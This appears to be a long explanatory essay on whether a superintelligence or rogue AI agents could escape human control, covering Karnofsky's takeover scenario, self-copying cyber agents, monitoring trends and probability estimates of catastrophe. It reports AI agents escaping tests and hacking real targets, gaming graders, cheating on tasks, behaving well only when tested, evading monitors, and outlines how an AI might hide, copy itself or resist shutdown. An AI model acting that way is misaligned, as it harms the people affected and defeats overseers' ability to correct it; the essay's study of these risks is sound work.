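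If spending on computers also kept growing at its recent rate of 2.5 times a year, the amount of AI work that computers could do would grow about tenfold a year. After a decade, they could run 10 billion AIs for every one running today, which is more than the number of people alive. Genewein and colleagues warn that the real rate could be much higher or lower, and that more advanced AIs may each need much more computing power.

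Drones get cheaper with mass production too, but an attacker can use most of them only once. A copy of an AI needs only time on a computer, which can then run another copy.

Could numbers alone be enough to defeat humanity? Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues that they could in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes that the AIs are no cleverer than skilled people, and asks what would happen if they tried together to overthrow humanity. His argument goes like this:

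1. Someone builds an AI that can do anything a person working remotely at a computer can do. Karnofsky assumes that this happens around 2036.
2. Training this AI takes far more computing power than running it. He assumes 10³⁰ operations to train it and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run it. Dividing one by the other gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so the developer could use the same computing power to run some 300 million copies for a year.
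3. The copies earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer. Their number may grow into the billions, and their economy may become as large as the human one.
4. They coordinate with one another against people.
5. They secure computers that people can't switch off, for example by recruiting human allies to rent them or by hiding what they are doing on their owners' machines.
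6. From there they build, seize or disable enough military equipment to defeat everyone else.

Three hundred million copies would be more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about those people even though they could never come to Earth.

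At about $7 per agent-hour, running 300 million copies for a year would cost roughly $19 trillion, more than half of America's annual economic output. Nobody could pay for that many copies now, even if today's agents could do everything a remote worker does. But if the price fell fourfold every year, running them for a year would cost about $19 billion after five years, which several technology companies could afford. So Karnofsky's arithmetic for the 2030s looks reasonable, though it could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

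The assumption that the AIs would coordinate is more doubtful. Many companies and governments will have AIs and could use some of them to put down a revolt by others. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AIs doesn't help people if the AIs side with one another. That is true, but he acknowledges that he is assuming they would.

He also admits that if the AIs' intentions became obvious early, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. He expects the AIs to behave well until they were likely to win, as rebels usually do before a revolution. Hundreds of millions of running copies would be hard to hide, but in his main scenario they don't have to hide, because people have paid for them to do useful work.

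If one copy of a model overlooks something, the other copies are likely to overlook it too, a weakness that a human population of the same size lacks. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns that scientists' ideas become more alike when everyone uses the same or similar models, and the ideas of copies of a single model are probably even more alike. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem by encouraging its groups of agents to explore different approaches.

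### Moves nobody has thought of

Karnofsky wrote partly for readers unconvinced by an older argument, in which the AI wins because it thinks better than people do. Bostrom imagined an AI with "cognitive superpowers". As Cold Takes summarises them, it could improve its own design, break into computers worldwide, manipulate people, make a fortune and invent weapons that were cheap and quick to build but could overpower any army. It would also plan well enough to wait until people could no longer detect and stop it.

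Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people should not feel safe from a superintelligence just because they can't say how it would win. They compare the situation to playing chess against a much stronger program. The player can be sure of losing but can't predict which moves will beat them, since anyone who could would play as well as the program.

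This makes the argument hard to test, since any method that a critic or supporter can describe is one that people have already imagined. One partial example comes from the Second World War, when Britain read much of the German navy's radio traffic. German officers suspected a leak several times, investigated, and concluded that their Enigma cipher machines were secure. They knew that someone might break the cipher in theory but didn't believe anyone could do it in practice. Yet the British also needed captured codebooks, specially built machines and a staff of about 9,000 by 1945. And once they knew where a submarine was, they still had to send ships or aircraft to sink it.

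The Navier–Stokes proof is mixed evidence about quality. Within days, the agents took a step that the leading experts had failed to take. But the unusual approach came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice "to do this ourselves", which suggests he thought people could have taken the step. The proof shows AI surpassing people at a very hard task in one field, whereas Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind ideas that no human would have found, in every field that matters to a conflict.

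In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Brian Tomasik doubted that an AI could come up with a plan for world domination that no human had thought of, though he found this more plausible if the AI was very alien. He was impressed by an argument from J. Storrs Hall, an earlier writer on AI, that an AI trying to become a superpower by improving itself would have to outpace the entire world economy, so it would do better to specialise and sell its services, as ambitious people do. But Tomasik noted that becoming a popular product would also help an AI spread copies of itself, and he thought that even a human-level AI that spread this way might be able to take control of infrastructure.

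Persuasion may matter most, because a plan can succeed with ordinary methods if enough people help. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, asks why the limit should lie exactly at the most persuasive human seen so far. It points out that someone who had never left a small village would not have predicted someone as persuasive as Ronald Reagan. The reply is convincing about the limit but doesn't show how far above Reagan an AI could get. An AI may not need to be unusually persuasive anyway if it can pay people who don't know whom they are working for.

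### What a clever planner has to wait for

Someone can believe that superintelligence is coming and still doubt that it would change the world quickly. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, treats these as separate claims. The best-known case for slow change is Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that new AI methods have little effect until companies turn them into products, people decide to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt, and that each of these stages limits how fast change can happen.

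Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the self-driving car. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers could expand their tests only gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits in drug testing and economic policy. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that an AI can't remove these limits by improving its own design, since the limits lie outside it.

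The AI Futures Project replies that self-driving cars were slow to develop because their software needed far more practice than a person does, and future AIs may need less. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. The group also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious institutions. Hospitals may take years to approve an AI tool, but in one survey 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. The group expects AI companies, governments and armies, the organisations that matter most in a conflict, to adopt new systems fastest. It concedes that progress will be harder with robots and factories.

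Moderna's Covid vaccine shows both sides of the dispute. The company settled on the design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The first volunteer received a dose in mid-March, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. A superintelligence that designed it instantly would have saved two days. Moderna spent most of the remaining eleven months showing that the vaccine was safe and effective, which someone who didn't care about safety could have skipped. But making the first doses also took time, and a hostile AI would need time for similar work.

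Some of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are regulation, liability and ordinary caution, which slow down people who obey the law but would do much less to slow an AI that was trying to defeat them. The other limits are physical, since chemical reactions, construction and shipping take time whoever is in charge. Staying secret would also slow such an AI, because ordering a thousand machines at once attracts more attention than ordering ten.

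Better thinking, unlike faster thinking alone, can shorten even the physical part of a project. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments, one after another, and each takes three months. A faster mind would still need two and a half years. More copies could run many experiments in parallel, if they had the equipment. A better mind might choose its experiments so well that it needed only two rounds, and finish in six months. It might also use what people have already built instead of building new factories. Torres describes a superintelligence's "fingers" as any electronic device within its reach, from laboratory equipment to satellites.

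Genewein and colleagues, who take rapid progress seriously, write that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent and that nobody can be certain it could, for example, cure ageing or reshape matter at will. Some problems may be impossible to solve with any amount of thought, or may need measurements that nobody has made. The physical objection is therefore a good reason to expect a takeover to need months or years rather than hours. It is a weaker reason to expect the takeover to fail, because people might not use the extra time if they didn't know anything was happening.

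Narayanan and Kapoor still hold the objection as AI improves, but they now attach a condition to it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended it "unless and until" there is a break with past progress, for instance because AI begins to improve itself without human help. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expected the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace. Narayanan thinks people can stay in control while they are involved at enough points in AI research, but could lose control if the research became a closed loop that ran without them.

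### The work people do for drones

In Ukraine, people came up with the fibre-optic cables and jet engines that got drones past new defences. A million drones cut off from their engineers would keep attacking in the same way until the defenders learned to stop them. A capable agent could notice that a method had failed and work out another.

A drone attack also ends when the drones run out of power, whereas a superintelligence that needed more time could stop, behave well and try again a year later.

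A superintelligence could try to prevent its owners from switching it off or scrapping it, which drones do not do. It would have a reason to if it had a long-term aim, because it couldn't achieve the aim once it was off. It could copy itself to another computer, for instance, or make itself so useful that nobody wanted to shut it down.

A drone army depends on its owner for money, factories and technicians, and could not resupply itself if it lost contact with that owner. A superintelligent agent with access to the internet and a bank account could look for all of these itself and hire people who did not know what they were helping to do. If drones turned out to be the wrong weapon, it could develop something else.

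But drones have the advantage of needing very little. Most can fly from a field with only a charger and a small crew. A superintelligence would depend on advanced chips that only a few factories can make, on data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and on people to repair both. Until it protected this equipment or found substitutes for it, its opponents would have large, fixed targets.

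### Cyber weapons that copy themselves

Some weapons could have part of an agent's power without being superintelligent. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes AI agents that plan and carry out cyber attacks for a state with no human involved. Dubber and Lazar think such weapons could cause a catastrophe. They use that word for enormous losses, and the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, is near the bottom of their range.

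Dubber and Lazar are much less worried about armed drones and robots. A machine that escapes human control still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, which limits the damage it can do. They compare a single rogue machine to an industrial accident. Software doesn't need these supplies and can copy itself.

An escaped cyber agent could scatter copies of itself around the world. It could also split one copy into pieces that run on different machines, and keep spares of each piece. If defenders cleaned some of the machines, the remaining pieces could restore what was missing. Defenders would have to find every piece to be sure they had removed the agent.

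Dubber and Lazar expect states to build these agents anyway. A small country that can't afford nuclear weapons could use one to threaten an enemy's electricity, fuel and water, and could set it to retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed the government. An agent that escaped would therefore have been designed to attack the services people need to live. It would have a fixed purpose, like a drone, but could change its methods and multiply.

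When Dubber and Lazar wrote, nobody was publicly known to have used such a weapon. They judged that AI tools could already handle every stage of a cyber attack except the last, in which the agent decides for itself how to complete its mission. That gap has probably narrowed since, judging by the two OpenAI agents that broke out of a test and hacked another AI company. Defenders can use the same tools. Genewein and colleagues also mention AI that found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, and drafted repairs for them.

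One objection is that these agents would be too fragile to work without supervision. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are much easier for software to interpret than a street or a forest, because the data travels in standard, labelled formats. In 2017 two simple programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world and caused more than $14 billion in damage, though neither could adapt. These attacks are good evidence that software can spread, but they killed hardly anyone. A catastrophe on the scale of the tsunami would require something like weeks without power and water over a wide area, and Dubber and Lazar don't estimate how likely that is.

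Size is a more serious problem for such an agent. A capable AI model takes up far more space than NotPetya did, so defenders might notice it moving, although Dubber and Lazar point to several thefts in which hackers copied hundreds of gigabytes before anyone noticed. The model also has to run, and they concede that it would be slow if split between distant machines. The agent could store fragments of itself almost anywhere, but it would run best on powerful chips, most of which are in data centres where somebody pays for their use and may ask where the capacity has gone.

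Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban would work, since a state can develop these agents in secret and inspectors would have little to count. They recommend finding better ways to detect the agents and splitting networks into sections so that an intruder in one can't reach the rest. They also want power and water companies to keep manual controls and paper records. An attacker then couldn't open a valve over the network, though it could still try to trick or bribe a worker into opening it.

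## How likely is a superintelligence that escapes human control?

Four things would have to happen for people to lose control of a superintelligence permanently. Somebody would have to build one, its aims would have to differ from what people intended, people would have to fail to notice or correct this, and the AI would have to gain enough power that nobody could regain control. Nearly all the evidence comes from AI systems well short of superintelligence, so it bears mostly on the early steps and very little on the last.

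### Will someone build it soon?

In the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. A company that had one would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would come close to superintelligence.

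METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let it see a good deal of internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, the chance of reaching that speed-up by November was less than 4 per cent under even their most aggressive model.

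They then extended the trend in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| The group's main model, fitted to METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI's skill at choosing and judging experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | late 2027 |
| Trend in the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the data comes from a single company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR thought much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors.

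AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot this year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted to "huge weaknesses" in their original method and moved their forecasts slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). All three updates moved the dates earlier, so the group may have been too cautious before. But a method that needed this much repair within a year could easily be wrong again.

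Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, writing in the same month as the forecast, still expected people and organisations to set the pace. Some recent evidence supports them. A study in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, found that coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5, a new Anthropic model, probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks. It solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, but it also misread subtle instructions and focused on the wrong measures of success. Anthropic has since released better models.

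Sceptics are right that human review is a bottleneck, but competition gives companies a strong reason to let AI check AI instead. This would speed up the research, but it would also remove the people most likely to notice a problem.

A superintelligence is likely within the next twenty years unless governments prevent it, even if the forecast by Lifland and colleagues is off by ten years. The case for 2027 in particular is much weaker.

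### Would it have the wrong aims?

Developers can't write an aim directly into a modern AI. They train it by rewarding behaviour, and quite different aims can produce the same rewarded behaviour. A coding AI that is rewarded whenever a program passes some tests may learn to write good programs or to tamper with the tests. *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of METR's study of agents at four AI companies early this year, reports that 16 per cent of successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

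In 2026 AI agents also attacked real targets that nobody had told them to attack. The worst case was the escape of OpenAI's test agents. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei thinks a group with the same misalignment and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage.

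Models from his own company, Anthropic, have also gone beyond what they were permitted to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes hacking tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran on Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the test allowed, and its actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

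Neither 9 in 43 nor 4 in 481 million is a useful estimate of how often AI is misaligned. AISI had asked the model to hack something, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off, so misbehavior was far more likely than in ordinary use. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model had little chance to attack anyone, since Anthropic's first scan flagged only 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access.

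One objection is that these models misunderstood their situation and had no bad aims. In Anthropic's four cases, Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the real internet. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company told Congress such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later backed away from the claim. The objection is weaker for the AISI tests, where the internet access was deliberate. Other incidents look more like blunders, such as when Claude gave the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and when it submitted incomplete visa applications on a State Department website.

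As far as anyone knows, none of these AIs had a lasting plan to gain power. Chasing a test score too hard for a few hours is very different from working against humanity for years. But companies want agents that can work towards one goal for months. An agent that did this while treating rules as obstacles would have a reason to resist being switched off.

Amodei argues convincingly that the same fault is more dangerous in a more capable system, but the danger grows only if the fault persists. Better training might remove it long before anyone builds a superintelligence. With present methods, a superintelligence with seriously wrong aims is a substantial possibility, but the evidence supports an estimate of 20 per cent about as well as one of 80 per cent.

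### Would people notice in time?

Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5 in similar tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have been more aware that someone was testing them. If an AI behaves well only when it suspects a test, good test results don't show that it is safe.

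Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Among other things, it claims that the models probably don't have strong abilities that they are hiding, and that if one did turn out to be misaligned, Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", and that a filter against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that nobody at Anthropic noticed for eleven months.

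Three METR staff members, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), then examined Anthropic's argument about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do worse. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models again.

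The low risk from current models is little reassurance about a superintelligence, which would not have the limited abilities that keep that risk low. People may also disagree about when AI systems have outgrown those limits. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

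When training can't guarantee good behaviour, developers fall back on monitoring. Usually a second AI reads an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works, and can stop the agent before it causes harm. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that monitoring is becoming less reliable. The newest models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when researchers ask them to. In tests where researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models were also more likely to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI thinks other methods can't yet fully replace monitoring written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these changes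 came faster than they had expected.

The models in these experiments were following instructions, so the results show what they can do and leave open whether they would do it unprompted. But monitors are mainly meant to protect people when they don't know what an AI is inclined to do, so a growing ability to get past them is worrying even if every current model is well-meaning.

People have also corrected some failures quickly. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests and a redesign of the tests. By October the institute could resume most of its work. An optimist can reasonably expect developers to learn from many more small failures like this before a large one.

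People can learn from a failure only if they find it. One of Anthropic's four break-ins happened in January 2026, but the company missed it in its first search and did not discover it until August. As far as anyone knows, the model had not tried to conceal anything. The seven-month delay did little harm, but a delay that long could be far too long with an AI that thinks much faster than people and has a reason to hide.

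### Would the failure be permanent?

An AI that escapes human control might still be stopped. The METR study of agents at four companies found that in February and March 2026 they could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment (copies of an AI running without their owner's permission), but could not have made it robust enough to survive a serious effort to remove it. Models have improved since, so the finding is somewhat out of date, but no rogue AI is known to have lasted.

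Amodei expects this to change soon. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would probably be the most expensive cyber attack in history, but it would be far from an existential catastrophe, because people could rebuild the networks, at great cost, and would be much more careful afterwards.

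Many sceptics reject the argument at this step. To make its victory permanent, an AI would have to keep its data centres running while billions of people and perhaps other AIs tried to stop it. Killing everyone would be harder still, because humans live on every continent and can survive with very little technology.

Killing everyone would be difficult, which is a good reason to think extinction is less likely than loss of control. But an AI could permanently disempower people without killing them all, and it might not have to fight for power. If companies and governments had already handed most of their work to AI because it did the work better, they might no longer be able to run a power grid or an army without it. People would then have trouble taking back control even from an AI they knew was misaligned.

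There is almost no direct evidence about this step. A superintelligence might find it easy, for the reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give, or might run into obstacles that no amount of thinking can remove. Anyone who estimates its probability is relying mainly on an opinion about how much intelligence can achieve.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is an 80 per cent chance that someone builds a superintelligence in the next twenty years, a 50 per cent chance that its aims are seriously wrong, a 30 per cent chance that people fail to correct this and a 40 per cent chance that the failure becomes permanent. The chance of the whole chain is

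0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.048,

or about 5 per cent.

The calculation is right only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The 30 per cent, for example, has to be the chance that people fail to correct a superintelligence that has the wrong aims. People who estimate the steps one at a time easily forget this, and the error can be large.

Suppose nobody knows whether giving an AI the right aims is easy or hard, and the two are equally likely. If it is hard, developers will get the aims wrong more often and have more trouble detecting and repairing their mistakes.

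| Step | If the problem is easy | If it is hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a superintelligence | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Its aims are seriously wrong | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| People fail to correct this | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| The failure becomes permanent | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| All four happen | 0.3% | 19.2% | 9.8% |

The average for each step is the same as in the first calculation, but the chance of catastrophe is now about 10 per cent, twice as high. This is because the failures tend to occur together, which multiplying the averages ignores.

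The same problem affects safety arguments. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, explains that many of the claims in Anthropic's risk report depend on one claim about how well the company can detect hidden behaviour. If that claim is wrong, the company's evidence about its models' aims and its grounds for trusting its safeguards may fail together.

One step can also make later ones less likely. If early, clumsy systems show wrong aims but do limited harm, people may become careful enough to avoid the later steps. A slower arrival of superintelligence would also help by giving researchers more time. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so he wants outside evaluators working inside AI companies, common limits on the speed of development and eventually an agreement that includes China.

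### More than 10 per cent

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that superintelligence put human lives at risk. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, then wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, adds that Hubinger considered current risks low, and presents the figure as the danger without proper safeguards. The quoted sentence doesn't include that condition. The condition matters because a 10 per cent chance without precautions is much less alarming than a 10 per cent chance that already accounts for the precautions people will probably take.

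Other researchers supported Hubinger without adopting his estimate. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" that people will very soon lose control of AI permanently, with catastrophic results. Christiano's worry covers more outcomes than Hubinger's, since people could lose control and survive. However, "meaningful" could mean a 2 per cent risk or a 30 per cent one.

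In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it "very small". The odds do depend on people's choices, but those choices can be forecast too, so a probability of catastrophe has to include a guess about whether people will choose well.

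Critics point out that these warnings come from people who sell AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race when Amodei called for a slower pace, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules that slow everyone down may suit the leading company, and a warning that a product is enormously powerful can also advertise it. Anthropic has not obviously slowed its own work. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that the company was working twice as fast as a year before.

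Commercial interest is a good reason to distrust an estimate of this risk, but it could bias the estimate in either direction. A company about to sell shares also has reasons to play down the chance that its product will kill people. Existing beliefs may bias these estimates more than money does, because people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, and journalists then ask them how dangerous it is.

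### What the surveys found

Surveys reach people with less at stake, but the newest one measures views on policy rather than estimates of risk. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Somebody could want this because they see a 1 per cent chance of extinction, or because they expect job losses and no chance of extinction.

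In the best-known survey that asked for probabilities, from 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked others about the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control AI, and the median was 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way AI could bring about that outcome, so its probability can't be higher than the total. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap suggests that the wording influenced the answers as much as any settled belief did.

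Professional forecasters were more optimistic. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, and 3 per cent among AI experts. The superforecasters' record is a good reason to take them seriously, but it comes mostly from questions about elections, economies and wars over the next year or so. They also underestimated AI progress, giving only about a 2 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' systems did so in July 2025.

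So the superforecasters probably underestimated how soon someone could build a superintelligence, but they may still have been right that it would be very unlikely to kill everyone. All the respondents answered before AI agents had solved a Millennium Prize problem or attacked another company, and they might well give different numbers today.

### The case for much lower numbers

Some sceptics object to the idea of superintelligence itself. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that intelligence isn't a single quantity that a machine can have more of. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, and a squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of nuts, but neither threatens human control. On this view, future AI will be far better than people at some things and worse at others. The June test of Mythos 5 fits this description quite well.

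Kelly's point is a good argument against treating superintelligence as a single threshold. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because an AI that was much better than people at hacking, research, persuasion and planning might escape control even if it remained worse at other tasks, such as folding laundry.

Sceptics can also point to a long history of failed predictions about AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Researchers have made similar predictions many times since, usually after real progress. But Simon was extrapolating from programs that could prove simple theorems and play weak chess, while today's forecasters can measure how much work AI already does at the companies that build it. The failed predictions are a good reason to doubt exact dates, but they are fairly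 weak evidence that the wait will last another forty years.

Shendruk objects to such estimates because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate how often they escape. She argues that a figure such as 10 per cent therefore has no data behind it and makes a guess look scientific. Her own article shows how easily the meaning of such figures can change. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but she at one point gives the deadline as 2030, which would make his claim far more extreme.

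She is right that nobody has measured this probability, but that is also a reason to doubt very low estimates. Someone who accepts the 80 per cent chance that a superintelligence is built, and gives each of the three later steps one chance in ten, gets a total of 0.08 per cent. To defend that figure, they would have to be confident that developers will usually get the aims right, that people will nearly always catch the exceptions, and that any AI they miss will nearly always lose. METR's reviewers could not be confident of the first two even for the models of July 2026.

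People who doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence at all have an easier position to defend, since they need to be right about only one thing. The AI Futures Project's forecast will soon provide a test of their view. If AI companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, and METR no longer finds that AI is speeding up the companies' progress, that will be a good reason to lower every figure that assumes a superintelligence is near.

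## Would a hostile AI need drones?

An AI could also take over a drone army. If that is the easiest way for an AI to kill people, every armed drone a government buys makes a hostile AI more dangerous, so the two risks partly overlap. If a hostile AI would have better methods, drones add little to the danger it poses.

### An argument on LessWrong

In the LessWrong post *Limit intelligent weapons*, Lucas Pfeifer accepted that intelligent weapons can spare civilians and keep soldiers out of danger, but he thought neither benefit justified the risk that the machines would turn on people. He warned that an AI that became malicious could seize drone swarms, armed robot dogs and AI-flown fighter jets and use them together. Replying to critics, he added that an escaped chatbot could do only as much damage as the systems it broke into allowed, so the most dangerous rogue AI would be one that got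 into military hardware.

One commenter argued that keeping weapons away from AI might save many lives but would never decide whether humanity survives. Suppose an AI uses weapons against its operators' wishes, and they try to stop it. If they eventually succeed, the AI was never an existential threat, however terrible the disaster. If they never succeed, the AI is capable enough that it could have acquired weapons without their help.

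The dilemma is incomplete because whether people can stop an AI depends partly on what it can take control of. A few dozen officers can't defeat a country by themselves, but such groups have often seized power by gaining control of the army. Similarly, an AI of middling ability might lose in a world with few automated weapons but win in a world full of them.

How much this matters depends on how long AIs remain at an intermediate level of ability. In AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI goes from matching the best human programmers to superintelligence in nine months. That would give armies little time to automate anything. If the same progress took fifteen years, they could automate a great deal.

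Other commenters thought weapons were a poor way to cause human extinction. One argued that even all the world's nuclear weapons would not kill everyone, and that an AI that fired a few would probably unite people against it and get its computers unplugged. Humans have wiped out many species, mostly by taking the land they needed and only occasionally by hunting them. Another commenter imagined an AI with enough economic power to gradually take over farmland for other uses. It could pay people to help, and none of them would think they were working towards extinction.

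Pfeifer replied that economic changes take months or years, while weapons can destroy a city in a day. He also thought that the longer and larger a secret operation was, the more likely someone would be to discover it. (His critic doubted that it would have to be secret, since a Chinese company, NetDragon Websoft, already had a chatbot as its chief executive.)

Pfeifer once broadened "weapon" to mean any tool that could be used to mount an attack, and a commenter objected that this would make a stock-trading program a weapon. The objection is fair, because almost anything dangerous would count as a weapon under that definition, making it trivially true that weapons are the main danger. On the ordinary definition, Pfeifer is probably right that weapons would be the quickest way for an AI to kill many people. But an AI that wanted permanent control might well prefer a slower method that gave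 nobody a reason to fight back.

### Find, kill, repeat

Turchin makes a better case that existing weapons matter. He notes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky assume a superintelligence could build its own military machinery after working out how proteins fold. An only mildly superhuman AI might not have time for this, and would use whatever robots and weapons it found.

The obstacle of predicting protein shapes has mostly gone. By 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a program far short of superintelligence, had predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. But nobody has used those predictions to build an army, so Turchin's broader point that an AI in a hurry would start with what people had already made still holds.

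Turchin then argues that a standing robot army would greatly reduce the intelligence needed to kill everyone. The machines would already be able to fly, recognise people and attack them, so a malicious program would only have to instruct them to find a human, kill the human and repeat. That instruction could also come from a hacker or a fairly limited AI, or be sent by mistake. Turchin concludes that the distinction between a drone catastrophe and an AI catastrophe is disappearing. He suggests that a drone catastrophe might come first, because it is technically simpler, and prevent anyone from building a superintelligence.

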